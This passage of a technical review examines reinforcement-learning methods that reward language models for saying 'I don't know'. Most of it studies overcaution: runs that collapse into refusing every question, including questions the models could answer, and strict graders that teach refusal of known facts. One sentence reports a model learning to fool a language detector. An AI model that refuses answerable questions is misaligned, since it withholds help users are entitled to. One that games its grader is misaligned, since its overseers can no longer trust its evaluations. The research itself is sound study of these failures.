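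Evidence from maths is closer to a test of self-knowledge, because it compares a model's abstentions with its own record on each problem. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how often their small model solved each grade-school problem before training. After training, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved less reliably and on 1% of the rest. The model was therefore selective, but it still answered most of the less reliable problems. This selectivity disappears when the penalty is too high. In the runs that collapsed at a penalty of about 9, the model refused even problems it had solved every time.

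Repeated attempts at a single puzzle all have the same difficulty and type. On a hard puzzle with five islanders that Mohamadi and colleagues describe, the model trained without a penalty was right 40.6% of the time and wrong 48.4% of the time. The model trained with λ = 1 abstained on 70.3% of its attempts and was wrong on 7.8%, which leaves at most 21.9% correct. Conditional accuracy therefore rose from 46% to as much as 74%. If the model had abstained based only on how the puzzle looked, it would have abstained at similar rates on attempts that would have been right and attempts that would have been wrong. However, this is one example that the researchers picked. The two models were also trained separately, so better reasoning could account for some of the rise.

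When asked again, the model with λ = 1 eventually solved most of the puzzles it had first refused, so whether it refuses depends partly on how a particular line of reasoning goes. For puzzles and maths, the model may be abstaining attempt by attempt rather than question by question, and a single "I don't know" is weak evidence that the problem is beyond it.

The same study has examples of the opposite fault. The model without a penalty solved one puzzle on every attempt, but the model with λ = 10 refused it 72% of the time. The model without a penalty also solved two other puzzles on about 86% and 88% of attempts, and the model with λ = 10 always refused them. Refusing those two is roughly what the reward favors, since its threshold is 91%, but refusing the first is a mistake under any penalty.

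### Transfer to other material

If a model has learned when it is likely to be wrong, it should keep answering questions in a subject it is good at, even if it was trained on something else. *TruthRL* tested this by giving GSM8K maths problems to the Llama model trained on CRAG.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
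| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Ternary reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The main finding is that the ternary model did not carry a habit of refusing over to maths. This is reassuring because R-Tuning did, refusing 91.3% of problems, most of which the untrained model could solve. But there is little evidence here on whether the ternary model learned which questions to refuse, because it refused only two more problems in every 100 than the untrained model, and some errors became correct answers. A binary model might have been just as accurate.

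R-Tuning's failure was also partly due to supervised fine-tuning itself, which cut the model's maths accuracy from 83.0% to 16.3% even without refusals in the training data. Compared with that fine-tuned model, about 85% of R-Tuning's refusals replaced wrong answers. Refusing at random would have given 84%, so the refusals were close to random.

Changing the question format within one subject is a harder test of the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on MedMCQA, whose exam questions have a median length of about ten words, and tested it on MedQA, whose 114-word questions describe patients. The two sets share no questions.

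| Penalty λ | Coverage, MedMCQA | Coverage, MedQA | Conditional accuracy, MedMCQA | Conditional accuracy, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 75.6% | 59.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 26.0% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 5.6% | 87.0% | 85.7% |

Conditional accuracy carried over almost completely, staying within three points at every penalty, but the share of questions answered did not carry over as well. At λ = 1 the model answered 22 percentage points more of MedQA than of MedMCQA, although without a penalty it was about equally accurate on both. By the test above, about 60% of its refusals on each set replaced errors, which is better than the 50% on MedMCQA and 48% on MedQA expected by chance, but not by much. A developer could not have predicted the refusal rate on the new format from the rate on the old one.

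These results all concern questions that have an answer the model may not know. Recognizing questions that nobody can answer is a different skill. If a problem asks how far a train travelled in two hours but never gives its speed, a careful reader can tell from the problem alone that something is missing. If a question asks what year the railway reached a small town, the answer is on record somewhere, but nothing in the question shows whether the model has learned it. Mohamadi and colleagues distinguish their method from Abstain-R1 on these grounds. Abstain-R1 rewards a model for refusing questions that the given information can't resolve and for explaining what is missing, while their reward assumes that every question has a checkable answer that the model may fail to find.

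A model can learn to refuse unanswerable questions without learning to decline answerable ones it doesn't know, and vice versa. Song and colleagues, for example, rewarded refusals only on unanswerable problems. A ternary reward could teach a model only to decline answerable questions it doesn't know, if every training question has an answer and the model learns to refuse only when its reasoning runs long or its samples disagree. A problem with a missing speed might not trigger either signal, because the model can assume a speed and calculate confidently from there. Benchmarks such as AbstentionBench, which centre on unanswerable questions, are therefore a poor guide to whether a model declines answerable questions it doesn't know.

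## When and why does training collapse into refusing everything?

Some training runs end with a model that refuses every question, including those it used to answer correctly. Granite got 46.8% of its medical questions right before Jha and colleagues trained it with an abstention value of 0.3, and answered none afterward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a puzzle model with a penalty of 20, and it too refused every question by the end of its 312-step run.

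Their run with a penalty of 10 came close to refusing everything. It refused 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 before it recovered. Refusals rose as the model learned to finish within the length limit, perhaps because "I don't know" is the easiest way to finish.

The recovery was possible because the model still answered occasionally. At a 97% refusal rate, about 22% of groups of eight responses contain at least one answer. Each training step used 256 puzzles, about 170 of them easy, so roughly 37 easy puzzles per step had an answer that the algorithm could reinforce. If the model had answered once in 10,000 attempts, an easy puzzle would have received an answer only about once every seven steps.

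### Why the KL anchor does not stop the slide

Che and colleagues prove that the KL anchor fails to prevent a collapse into refusing everything, even though it should work against one because the starting model answers most questions.

The decision to answer can be modeled with a number v for each question, where the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A v of 2 means an 88% chance of answering, 0 means 50%, and −4.6 means 1%. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for refusing and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability q of being right, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average, so the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Training moves v in proportion to the slope of this reward, σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). When the model almost always refuses, σ′(v) is close to zero, so training barely changes v.

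The anchor subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chance of answering has moved from its starting value. The slope of that divergence is σ′(v)(v − v₀), where v₀ is the starting value of v. The same factor therefore weakens both forces, and the total push on v is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The table gives both forces for a question where answering loses 2 points on average. The model starts with an 88% chance of answering, and β is 0.001, the weight that *TruthRL* used.

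| Chance of answering | v | σ′(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | 0.105 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.50 | +0.0005 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.0099 | −0.020 | +0.00007 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 0.0001 | −0.0002 | +0.000001 |

The anchor never exceeds 1% of the reward's push. The two would balance only at v = −1,998, where the chance of answering is practically zero. With β = 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues call typical, they would balance at v = −38, where the chance is still practically zero.

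This anchor also penalises total refusal only lightly. For a model that initially answers 88% of the time, the KL divergence at total refusal is about 2.1, so the penalty at β = 0.001 is 0.002 points per question. In a model fitted to public benchmark scores, Che and colleagues calculate that total refusal beats the starting behaviour at any anchor weight below 0.116. If the starting model answers 99.9% of the time, the threshold is 0.041.

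The usual KL penalty discourages the trained model from doing things the starting model rarely did. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence instead penalises the model for no longer doing things the starting model often did, and that penalty grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero. According to the theory, the reversed penalty would keep the answer rate roughly proportional to β. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, fades in the same way as the usual KL penalty and doesn't help.

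### What a collapse requires

For a single question, the fading factor does little harm. If answering loses reward, refusing is correct, and if answering gains reward, training pushes the model towards answering. The harm arises when training on other questions also pushes the model to refuse questions it should answer. Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, this happens only if answering everything loses reward on average, all questions share a readout, and the model can abstain during training.

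With a shared readout, the model computes v for each question from an internal score between 0 and 1, something like a confidence estimate. It multiplies the score by a weight and adds an offset. The weight and offset are the same for all questions, so if training lowers the offset, the chance of answering falls for every question.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, so that answering beats abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above about 82%. Suppose also that 80% of the training questions are hard, and the model gets them right 25% of the time, while the other 20% are easy, and it gets them right 95% of the time. Answering a hard question then earns −3.125 on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.725.

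| Behaviour | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

Refusing every question achieves 94% of the possible improvement, and the model can get there just by lowering the offset. To get the rest, it has to increase the weight on the internal score, which distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. But the gradient for that weight also contains the factor σ′(v), which is tiny once the offset has dropped.

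Each condition is necessary. If the penalty were 0.5, answering every question in this example would earn about 0.085 on average, so training would initially raise the offset. If each question had its own gate, losses on hard questions would not affect easy ones, and each gate would settle on the right decision unless its question was very close to the threshold.

Che and colleagues propose fixing the collapse by removing abstention as an action. The model always answers during training and also reports its confidence c, which a scoring rule compares with the outcome. The expected gradient on c is 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the answer is correct, and it doesn't vanish as c approaches zero. After training, a threshold on c can decide which answers to withhold.

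### Why the reward curve looks healthy

A collapse can look like progress in the average training reward. In the simplest case, every question has the same negative m. Once answers are rare, σ′(v) is nearly equal to σ(v), the chance of answering, so v falls at a rate of |m| × σ(v) and the chance of answering falls at a rate of |m| × σ(v)². After training time t, roughly the number of steps multiplied by their size, the chance of answering is about 1/(|m|t). The average reward is m times that chance, or about −1/t, so it rises toward zero as training continues.

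So the reward rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches zero. If m is −2, the average reward at t = 100 is about −0.01, and the model answers 0.5% of the questions. The hallucination rate has also fallen almost to zero, so the collapse is visible only in coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

For mixed questions with a shared readout, Che and colleagues prove that the average loss stays between c/(t log² t) and C/t, where c and C are constants, until the model begins to recover. In their simulations, the loss followed nearly the same curve for anchor weights from 0.0001 to 0.01. They checked the proof's technical conditions on each run.

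When abstaining is worth 0, a model that refuses everything gets a reward of exactly 0, so a reward that levels off just below zero may be a sign of collapse. A reward clearly above zero can only come from a model that answers some questions and is usually right when it does.

The theory also predicts that the plateau eventually ends. The weight on the internal score keeps growing very slowly, and at some point the remaining answers come mostly from easy questions. In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the average reward crossed zero at about t = 11,500, but the model's most likely response to every question remained a refusal until sometime between t = 30,000 and t = 50,000.

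Small changes in the penalty greatly changed how long the simulated model took to start answering again. With penalties up to 3.5, it was answering some questions by t = 10, if it had stopped at all. With a penalty of 4, it took between 7,400 and more than 10 million units of time to resume, depending on how well the internal score separated easy questions from hard ones. The average accuracy in these simulations was 55%, so answering everything loses reward at any penalty above about 1.2. Even in the theory's own simulations, therefore, meeting the loss condition is far from guaranteeing a lasting collapse.

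### Group normalisation during a collapse

The 1/t law assumes that the algorithm doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it, as standard GRPO does, affects both how fast the policy changes and where it ends up.

As answers become rarer, the rewards in a group vary less, so dividing by their spread strengthens the push toward abstaining. While a group still contains several answers, this makes the loss fall as 1/t² instead of 1/t, so the collapse is faster. A larger penalty speeds it up only slightly, because the spread grows with the penalty.

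The behaviour changes again when the chance of answering drops below about one in G, where G is the group size. Few groups then contain more than one answer, so every λ has the same effect as λ = 1 and the threshold moves to one half.

The two regimes can conflict. On a question the model gets right 70% of the time, with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, training pushes the model towards refusing while answers are common and towards answering once they are rare. With a separate gate for each question, the chance of answering settles somewhere around 1/G, where G is the group size, so the model refuses such questions more often when groups are larger.

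This also suggests that group normalisation could stop some models from collapsing completely. Once refusals dominate, the push on the shared offset should turn upwards if the model is right on more than half of its questions on average, but it stays downwards if the model is right on fewer than half. Che and colleagues don't draw this conclusion for models with a shared readout, but it follows from the same arithmetic.

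A test of the predictions used a four-parameter gate attached to Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose weights stayed fixed, with groups of 64 and 256 responses and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The point where the behaviour changes should move by a factor of about 4 between the two group sizes, and it moved by a factor of 3.79. Below that point, the push was the same for every penalty. These results confirm the arithmetic on real answers, but the language model wasn't learning, so the nearly overlapping abstention curves in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* are still the more direct evidence.

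Some training systems discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new ones. This does not lessen the collapse for a given number of generated responses, because the discarded groups had no effect on the model. Che and colleagues show that discarding them makes each step more effective only by generating proportionally more responses. At an answer rate of 0.1%, for example, about 99% of groups of eight contain only refusals and would be discarded.

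### Collapse in a real language model

The main experiment trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The threshold was 82%, and Che and colleagues chose the questions so that answering everything would lose reward. The model answered correctly only 15–35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%.

They also reduced the decision to a single token. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and refusing ended the response, so they could read the exact probability of answering from the model. They trained with RLOO, so group normalisation can't explain the results.

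The researchers tracked 500 held-out questions from the high-accuracy group. The median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three runs, which differed only in their random seeds. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The researchers sampled 256 answers per question at several points, and in each run accuracy stayed above the threshold with 95% confidence on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

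A control run used the same questions, random numbers and anchor but removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, in all three seeds. So in the original run, losses on questions the model didn't know had taught it to refuse questions it did know. This is strong evidence that the questions share a readout.

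The evidence about the anchor is weaker. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the anchor gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient was 108. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that a different anchor would have prevented the collapse, because only the simulations compare anchors. When Che and colleagues replaced the KL term with a penalty on how far the weights had moved, the simulated model recovered nearly the ideal coverage if its internal score was good (47%, against an ideal of 47%) or fairly good (23%, against 26%). With a poor internal score, it still answered nothing.

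The experiment was also run once with the larger Qwen2.5 7B, which was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the average was only 0.65, so the model probably still refused about a third of these questions. The 1.5B runs did not recover within 8,000 steps. A single 7B run can't establish how recovery time depends on model size.

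Most published sweeps of reward values last between 150 and 500 steps. That is too short to show a recovery this late, so a collapse in one of them might not be permanent. Still, few developers would continue a collapsed run for thousands of steps in the hope that it would recover.

The biggest difference from ordinary training is the one-token gate. In the sweeps by Jha and colleagues and by Mohamadi and colleagues, the model reasons before it decides, and the decision can depend on how the reasoning went. No experiment has tested the theory on refusals made after reasoning. The theorems also don't cover a transformer whose weights all affect both its answers and its refusals, although the experiment shows that one can collapse. Both models in the experiment belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the mixture of questions was deliberately unfavourable.

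### Does the loss condition predict the published collapses?

The loss condition holds whenever the answering threshold is above the model's average accuracy, so it is easy to check on published runs. The comparison below combines figures from several papers, none of which makes it. The fourth column gives the average reward for answering everything minus the reward for refusing everything, so the condition holds where the number is negative. The accuracy for the medical questions is from the model before training with the ternary reward, and the accuracy for the puzzles and MATH is from the model trained without a penalty.

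| Run | Threshold | Accuracy | Gain from answering everything | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B, medical, a = 0 | 50% | 47% | −0.06 | 78% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, medical, a = 0.3 | 65% | 47% | −0.36 | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, medical, a = 0.3 | 65% | 67.5% | +0.05 | 41% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, medical, λ = 5 | 83% | 48% | −2.1 | 93% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, medical, λ = 10 | 91% | 48% | −4.7 | 99.6% |
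| Qwen3 1.7B, puzzles, λ = 10 | 91% | 84% | −0.76 | about 40% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, puzzles, λ = 20 | 95% | 84% | −2.4 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH, λ = 10 | 91% | 88.5% | −0.26 | 34% |

The condition fits the results fairly well. Every run that ended in total or near-total refusal met it, and the one run that didn't meet it kept answering. That run is borderline, though, because it would meet the condition if Qwen3 4B's accuracy were the 61% it reached after training with a lower abstention value.

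Group normalisation may explain why Granite collapsed completely and Qwen3 4B didn't. Jha and colleagues used GRPO, so the threshold should drift towards one half as refusals become common. Granite's accuracy is below one half and Qwen3 4B's is well above it.

The condition can't be used to predict which of the runs that meet it will collapse, as the puzzle run with a penalty of 10 and the MATH run show. The MATH run met the condition only narrowly, and its result depends partly on which checkpoint Mohamadi and colleagues reported. They saved the model every 10 steps and chose the checkpoint with the best reward on validation problems, which was step 110. They describe an unstable period of heavy refusal before that step. Choosing the best checkpoint would hide any collapse that came later.

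Accuracy can also change a lot during a run. At the start of the puzzle training, the length limit cut off so many responses that answering everything lost reward even with a penalty of 2. The model soon learned to finish in time, and the models trained with penalties of 2 and 5 continued to answer most of the easy puzzles.

Total refusal isn't always a failure. On the medical questions, the model trained with a penalty of 5 would score about −0.03 at a penalty of 10, so refusing nearly everything was the better policy. Granite lost very little reward by collapsing, because its version trained with an abstention value of 0 would earn about 0.32 per question at an abstention value of 0.3, where total refusal earns 0.30.

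The puzzle collapse is different. When scored with a penalty of 20, the model trained with a penalty of 10 did far better than the one that refused everything. The puzzles are therefore the clearest case in these sweeps of collapse lowering the score, but they provide no evidence for the part of the theory about the anchor, because Mohamadi and colleagues had switched off the KL term.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

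Che and colleagues give several reasons why *TruthRL* reduced hallucinations without a collapse. One is its penalty of 1, which group normalisation leaves unchanged. Another is that its training questions may be easy enough, particularly with retrieved documents, that answering everything earns a positive reward. They add that if the loss condition does hold, reward would rise in a plateau, so a rising reward is not evidence against one.

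The CRAG results allow a rough check that neither paper makes. The model trained with a binary reward answers nearly everything, so at TruthRL's reward values, the loss condition holds if that model's accuracy is below 50%.

| Model | Accuracy when answering nearly everything | Average reward when answering nearly everything | Coverage with ternary reward | Average reward with ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
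| Llama, with documents | 60.3% | +0.21 | 76% | +0.37 |
| Qwen, with documents | 53.7% | +0.08 | 68% | +0.33 |
| Llama, from memory | 42.8% | −0.14 | 55% | +0.22 |
| Qwen, from memory | 35.3% | −0.29 | 34% | +0.16 |

The explanation fits the results with documents, where both models are right more than half the time. From memory, both models meet the loss condition, but neither collapsed. Their average rewards are well above zero, so they can't be on the plateau. Qwen answered a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. This counterexample assumes that the models tested from memory also trained that way. If they trained with documents, their accuracy in training was higher and the condition may not have held.

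A more likely explanation is that these models lost too little by answering everything, only 0.14 to 0.29 points per question, compared with more than 2 points in the one-token experiments. In the simulations, lasting collapses appeared only with penalties of about 4 or more. TruthRL's models were also good at telling which questions they could answer, and in the simulations a better internal score usually raised the penalty at which the model got stuck refusing everything.

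Llama's run with documents and an abstention value of 0.5 supports the same conclusion, since the model kept answering most questions even though the threshold was far above its accuracy. Group normalisation may have helped here, because Llama was right more than half the time. The method did collapse when *TruthRL* used a simple rule-based grader, which changes how often the model is marked correct.

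The distinction matters because the loss condition is probably common. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that scores models with (1, 0, −1). When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. If the rest refuse whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, training them with these values on similar questions would at first push them towards refusing more. TruthRL's runs from memory suggest that this doesn't have to end in total refusal.

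## How much depends on the grader and on how the model starts?

When Wei and colleagues changed only the training grader in *TruthRL*, from a language model to a simple rule-based program, Llama's truthfulness score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to −3.6 and its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 3.6%. These figures imply that the model got essentially nothing right and abstained on about 96% of the questions.

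Wei and colleagues explain that a language model captures partial correctness and nuanced errors better than rules do. However, their grading prompt allows only a score of 0 or 1, so the grader can't give partial credit. A likelier cause, which they didn't test, is that the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. One of their examples asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a sentence saying she has never won it, and the model being graded answered 0. The language model grader accepted this answer, but a program that compares strings would probably reject it.

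Before training, Llama was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it answered, just above the 50% needed for answering to gain reward on average. If the grader rejected more than about 6% of its correct answers, answering would lose reward on average, which is one of the conditions for collapse that Che and colleagues identified.

### How grading errors move the threshold

Suppose the grader rejects a share m of right answers (its false-negative rate) and accepts a share e of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). If the model's chance of being right is p, the grader accepts its answer with probability p(1 − m) + (1 − p)e. Training compares this probability with the answering threshold t, so answering pays when

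p > (t − e)/(1 − m − e).

With t = 0.5 and no false positives, a grader that rejects 20% of right answers raises the required chance of being right to 62.5%. If it rejects 40%, the required chance is 83%. At 50%, no answer earns more on average than abstaining, however sure the model is.

Some graders are much worse than that. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning olympiad-level problem solving from textbooks, checked 6,720 answers from Qwen3 8B with a rule-based program, which accepted 739. A language model then accepted 1,753 of the rejected answers, so if its verdicts are right, the program had missed 70% of the correct answers. With this grader and rewards of (1, 0, −1), a model that was always right would average about −0.4 per answer, less than the 0 it would get for abstaining. *StudyBench* uses only the rule-based program for its training reward because it assumes that the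 program accepts no wrong answers. This choice is reasonable with a binary reward, but with a ternary reward it would teach the model to abstain.

Binary rewards tolerate false negatives better than ternary rewards do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, explains that under a binary reward these errors multiply the training signal by 1 − m − e. A right answer therefore still scores higher on average than a wrong one as long as that factor is positive. Under a ternary reward, false negatives lower the average reward for a right answer but not the reward for abstaining, so a right answer can score lower on average than an abstention.

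*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case in which the grader rejected every answer in English and the models had no option to abstain. Training started slowly but then worked, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo, another open model, learned to fool the language detector. With a ternary reward, saying "I don't know" would probably have been an easier way to avoid the penalty.

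The best evidence that false negatives cause refusals comes from Yue and Vance, who trained models on NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions, with a reward equivalent to (1, 0, −1). They graded answers by matching text against short reference answers. This method rejected 37–39% of the NQ-open answers that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged correct in an audit, compared with 4–13% on TriviaQA and PopQA.

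The published scores imply that Llama's usual answer was right on about 58% of new NQ-open questions, but that the answer key would accept it on only about 36% of the questions. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of the questions and scored slightly lower than before. Qwen refused every question in four of six runs. When forced to answer, those four models got only 4% right, compared with 26% for the untrained model, so they had also become worse at answering.

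A language model that could see the reference answer was a better grader on this dataset. Training with it raised Qwen's score from 55.1 to 61.3 and Llama's from 59.8 to 65.1, excluding collapsed runs, on Yue and Vance's scale, where an abstention earns 50 points. One of the two Qwen runs with this grader also collapsed, so better grading reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Lenient and strict judges

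Many questions have no answer key, so developers use a language model to judge answers. Yue and Vance trained models with judges that saw only the question and the proposed answer. Each judge estimated the probability that the answer was correct and, by default, accepted it if that probability was above 50%. To make a judge stricter, they raised this cut-off until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers.

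The table shows the results on PopQA with Qwen3.5 9B as the judge. The formula above gives the required chance of being right, and the last three columns are percentages of new questions.

| Trained model and judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Required chance of being right | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, default | 10% | 33% | 30% | 62 | 31 | 7 |
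| Qwen2.5 7B, accepts 50% | 28% | 5% | 67% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, accepts 35% | 47% | 2% | 94% | 35 | 2 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 13% | 49% | 3% | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accepts 50% | 42% | 6% | 85% | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accepts 35% | 56% | 2% | over 100% | 38 | under 1 | 61 |

The models abstained more when the required chance was higher, as the formula predicts. But in the last row, Llama still answered 39% of the questions, where the formula predicts none. The formula assumes that a judge's mistakes are spread evenly, but a strict judge accepts nearly every answer to some questions and rejects nearly every answer to others.

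The default judge was too lenient to teach abstention. With the answer key, Qwen abstained on 38% of questions and got 10% wrong, but with the default judge it abstained on 7% and got 31% wrong.

Another option is to keep the lenient judge and raise the reward for abstaining. Yue and Vance tried rewards of 1 for an accepted answer, 0.85 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer, which puts the threshold at 85%. They left out group normalisation, which would have cancelled much of the change. Qwen abstained on 17% of the questions and got 33% wrong when trained with the lenient judge. When trained with the answer key, it abstained on 38% and got 16% wrong. Both sets of results were scored with the answer key. Llama abstained on 5% with the judge and 15% with the key.

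A higher abstention value can't correct a judge that reliably accepts a particular wrong answer, since that answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.85. Llama judged by OLMo, one of the four combinations of model and judge, did come close to the results with the answer key, with 15% abstentions and 18% wrong answers. Each result comes from only one or two runs. The higher value also didn't make Qwen abstain more with the answer key, possibly because the undivided rewards were weak compared with the strong KL anchor.

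### Which errors the model passes on to new questions

A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly affect the model's answers to the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions. The model had memorised particular wrong answers that the judge rewarded, and these did not help it on new questions. A lenient judge still does harm on new questions, because the model never learns to abstain.

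Yue and Vance's tests with deliberately flawed graders showed that a grader's mistakes about a whole kind of question do carry over to the trained model. The clearest example with a real judge is the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama could correctly name 187 of the 270 tested. After training with the strictest version of the Qwen judge, it refused to name 98% of those 187, but only 1% of the capitals of present-day states.

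Only 17 of the 750 training questions were about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, the judge gave "Rome", the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% probability of being correct, below the 98% cut-off.

To show that these few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the 12 answers. When the grader accepted all 12, Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it knew. Llama refused 85% when the grader rejected four of the answers and 97% when it rejected all 12. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

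The models often refused more questions than their judges required. With judges at the strictest cut-off, Llama refused to name 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. When forced to answer, it gave the right capital for 95% of those it had refused, so it had not forgotten them.

This loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while models trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same abstention rate. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Llama trained with the majority vote refused 95% of the former-state capitals it knew.

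Sonnet, used as a judge without a reference answer, caused no such refusals. Yue and Vance tested a much cheaper method that uses no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model, and if at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise only "I don't know" earned the reward. Models trained this way scored on average 0.2 points lower than models trained with the real answer key, and none of the 18 runs collapsed. Llama refused to name 11% of the former-state capitals it knew.

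The method depends on how well the untrained model's confidence tracks its accuracy. For Qwen on TriviaQA, answers that 20 to 25 of the 32 samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time. Training on these answers taught the model to answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points below the model trained with the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 samples fixed this, but finding the right cut-off requires a sample of questions with known answers.

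### A response the model never gives

Even with a perfect grader, training can't reinforce a response that the model never writes. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of MATH problems before training, although the prompt told it to do so when unsure. At that rate, about 0.24% of groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, or about 19 groups in one pass through 8,000 problems. On the medical questions, where "I don't know" was one of the listed options, Granite started at 6.6%, so about 42% of groups would contain an abstention.

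After reinforcement learning alone, with a = −0.25, Granite abstained on none of the MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, so the training had the same effect as an ordinary binary reward. Jha and colleagues attribute the lack of abstention to insufficient exploration, which is consistent with the results. But at this abstention value, answering earns more than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct exceeds 37.5%, so answering was the better choice on average. A run with a higher abstention value would have been a better test, but they report only this one.

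Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, found that reinforcement learning can build on a habit the model already has. Reinforcement learning alone raised the share of unanswerable questions that their Qwen2.5 3B refused from 9.4% to 65.1%. The model was also rewarded for explaining what information was missing, but its rate of correct explanations rose only from 0.6% to 8.5%. When supervised training came first, that rate was 37.0% before reinforcement learning and 55.1% after it. Supervised training first therefore mattered far more for explaining, which the untrained model rarely did correctly, than for refusing.

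### Two warm starts

Jha and colleagues tried two warm starts with Granite. One trained the model on reference answers, with a random 30% replaced by "I don't know". The other, based on R-Tuning, replaced the answers to questions that the untrained model had got wrong. The second should work better because it gives the model information about its own knowledge.

On the medical questions, neither warm start made refusals more selective. The table gives percentages of about 100 test questions.

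| Abstention value a | Random labels: correct / wrong / abstained | Informed labels: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 39 / 58 / 3 | 48 / 46 / 4 |
| −0.25 | 39 / 40 / 21 | 47 / 45 / 8 |
| 0 | 13 / 14 / 73 | 47 / 46 / 7 |

With random labels, the abstention rate rose with a, but conditional accuracy never exceeded 49%, compared with 48% before training. With informed labels, the model abstained on 4–8% of the questions at every value of a. Reinforcement learning without a warm start reached a conditional accuracy of 71% at a = 0, though the model answered few questions.

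On MATH, both warm starts did make the model abstain. The truthfulness scores and conditional accuracies below follow from the published percentages.

| Training on MATH | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.03 | 46% | −8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone, a = −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0 | 66% | 32 |
| Random labels first, a = −0.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 57% | 9 |
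| Informed labels first, a = −0.95 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 5.4 | 27% | −44 |
| Informed labels first, a = −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 39% | −12 |
| Informed labels first, a = 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 96.1 | 49% | 0 |

Jha and colleagues point out that the warm start with random labels halved wrong answers compared with the untrained model, while lowering accuracy by about 10 points. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, it produced 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone, which never abstained, was better even if an abstention counts as half a correct answer.

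The informed warm start did worse still. At a = −0.5, its conditional accuracy was 39%, lower than before training. The model had become much worse at maths. At a = −0.95, it answered nearly every problem and got only 27% of its answers right. Its refusals were still somewhat selective. At a = −0.5, it refused 39 more problems per 100 than at a = −0.95, and about nine in ten of these extra refusals replaced a wrong answer, compared with 73% for random refusals.

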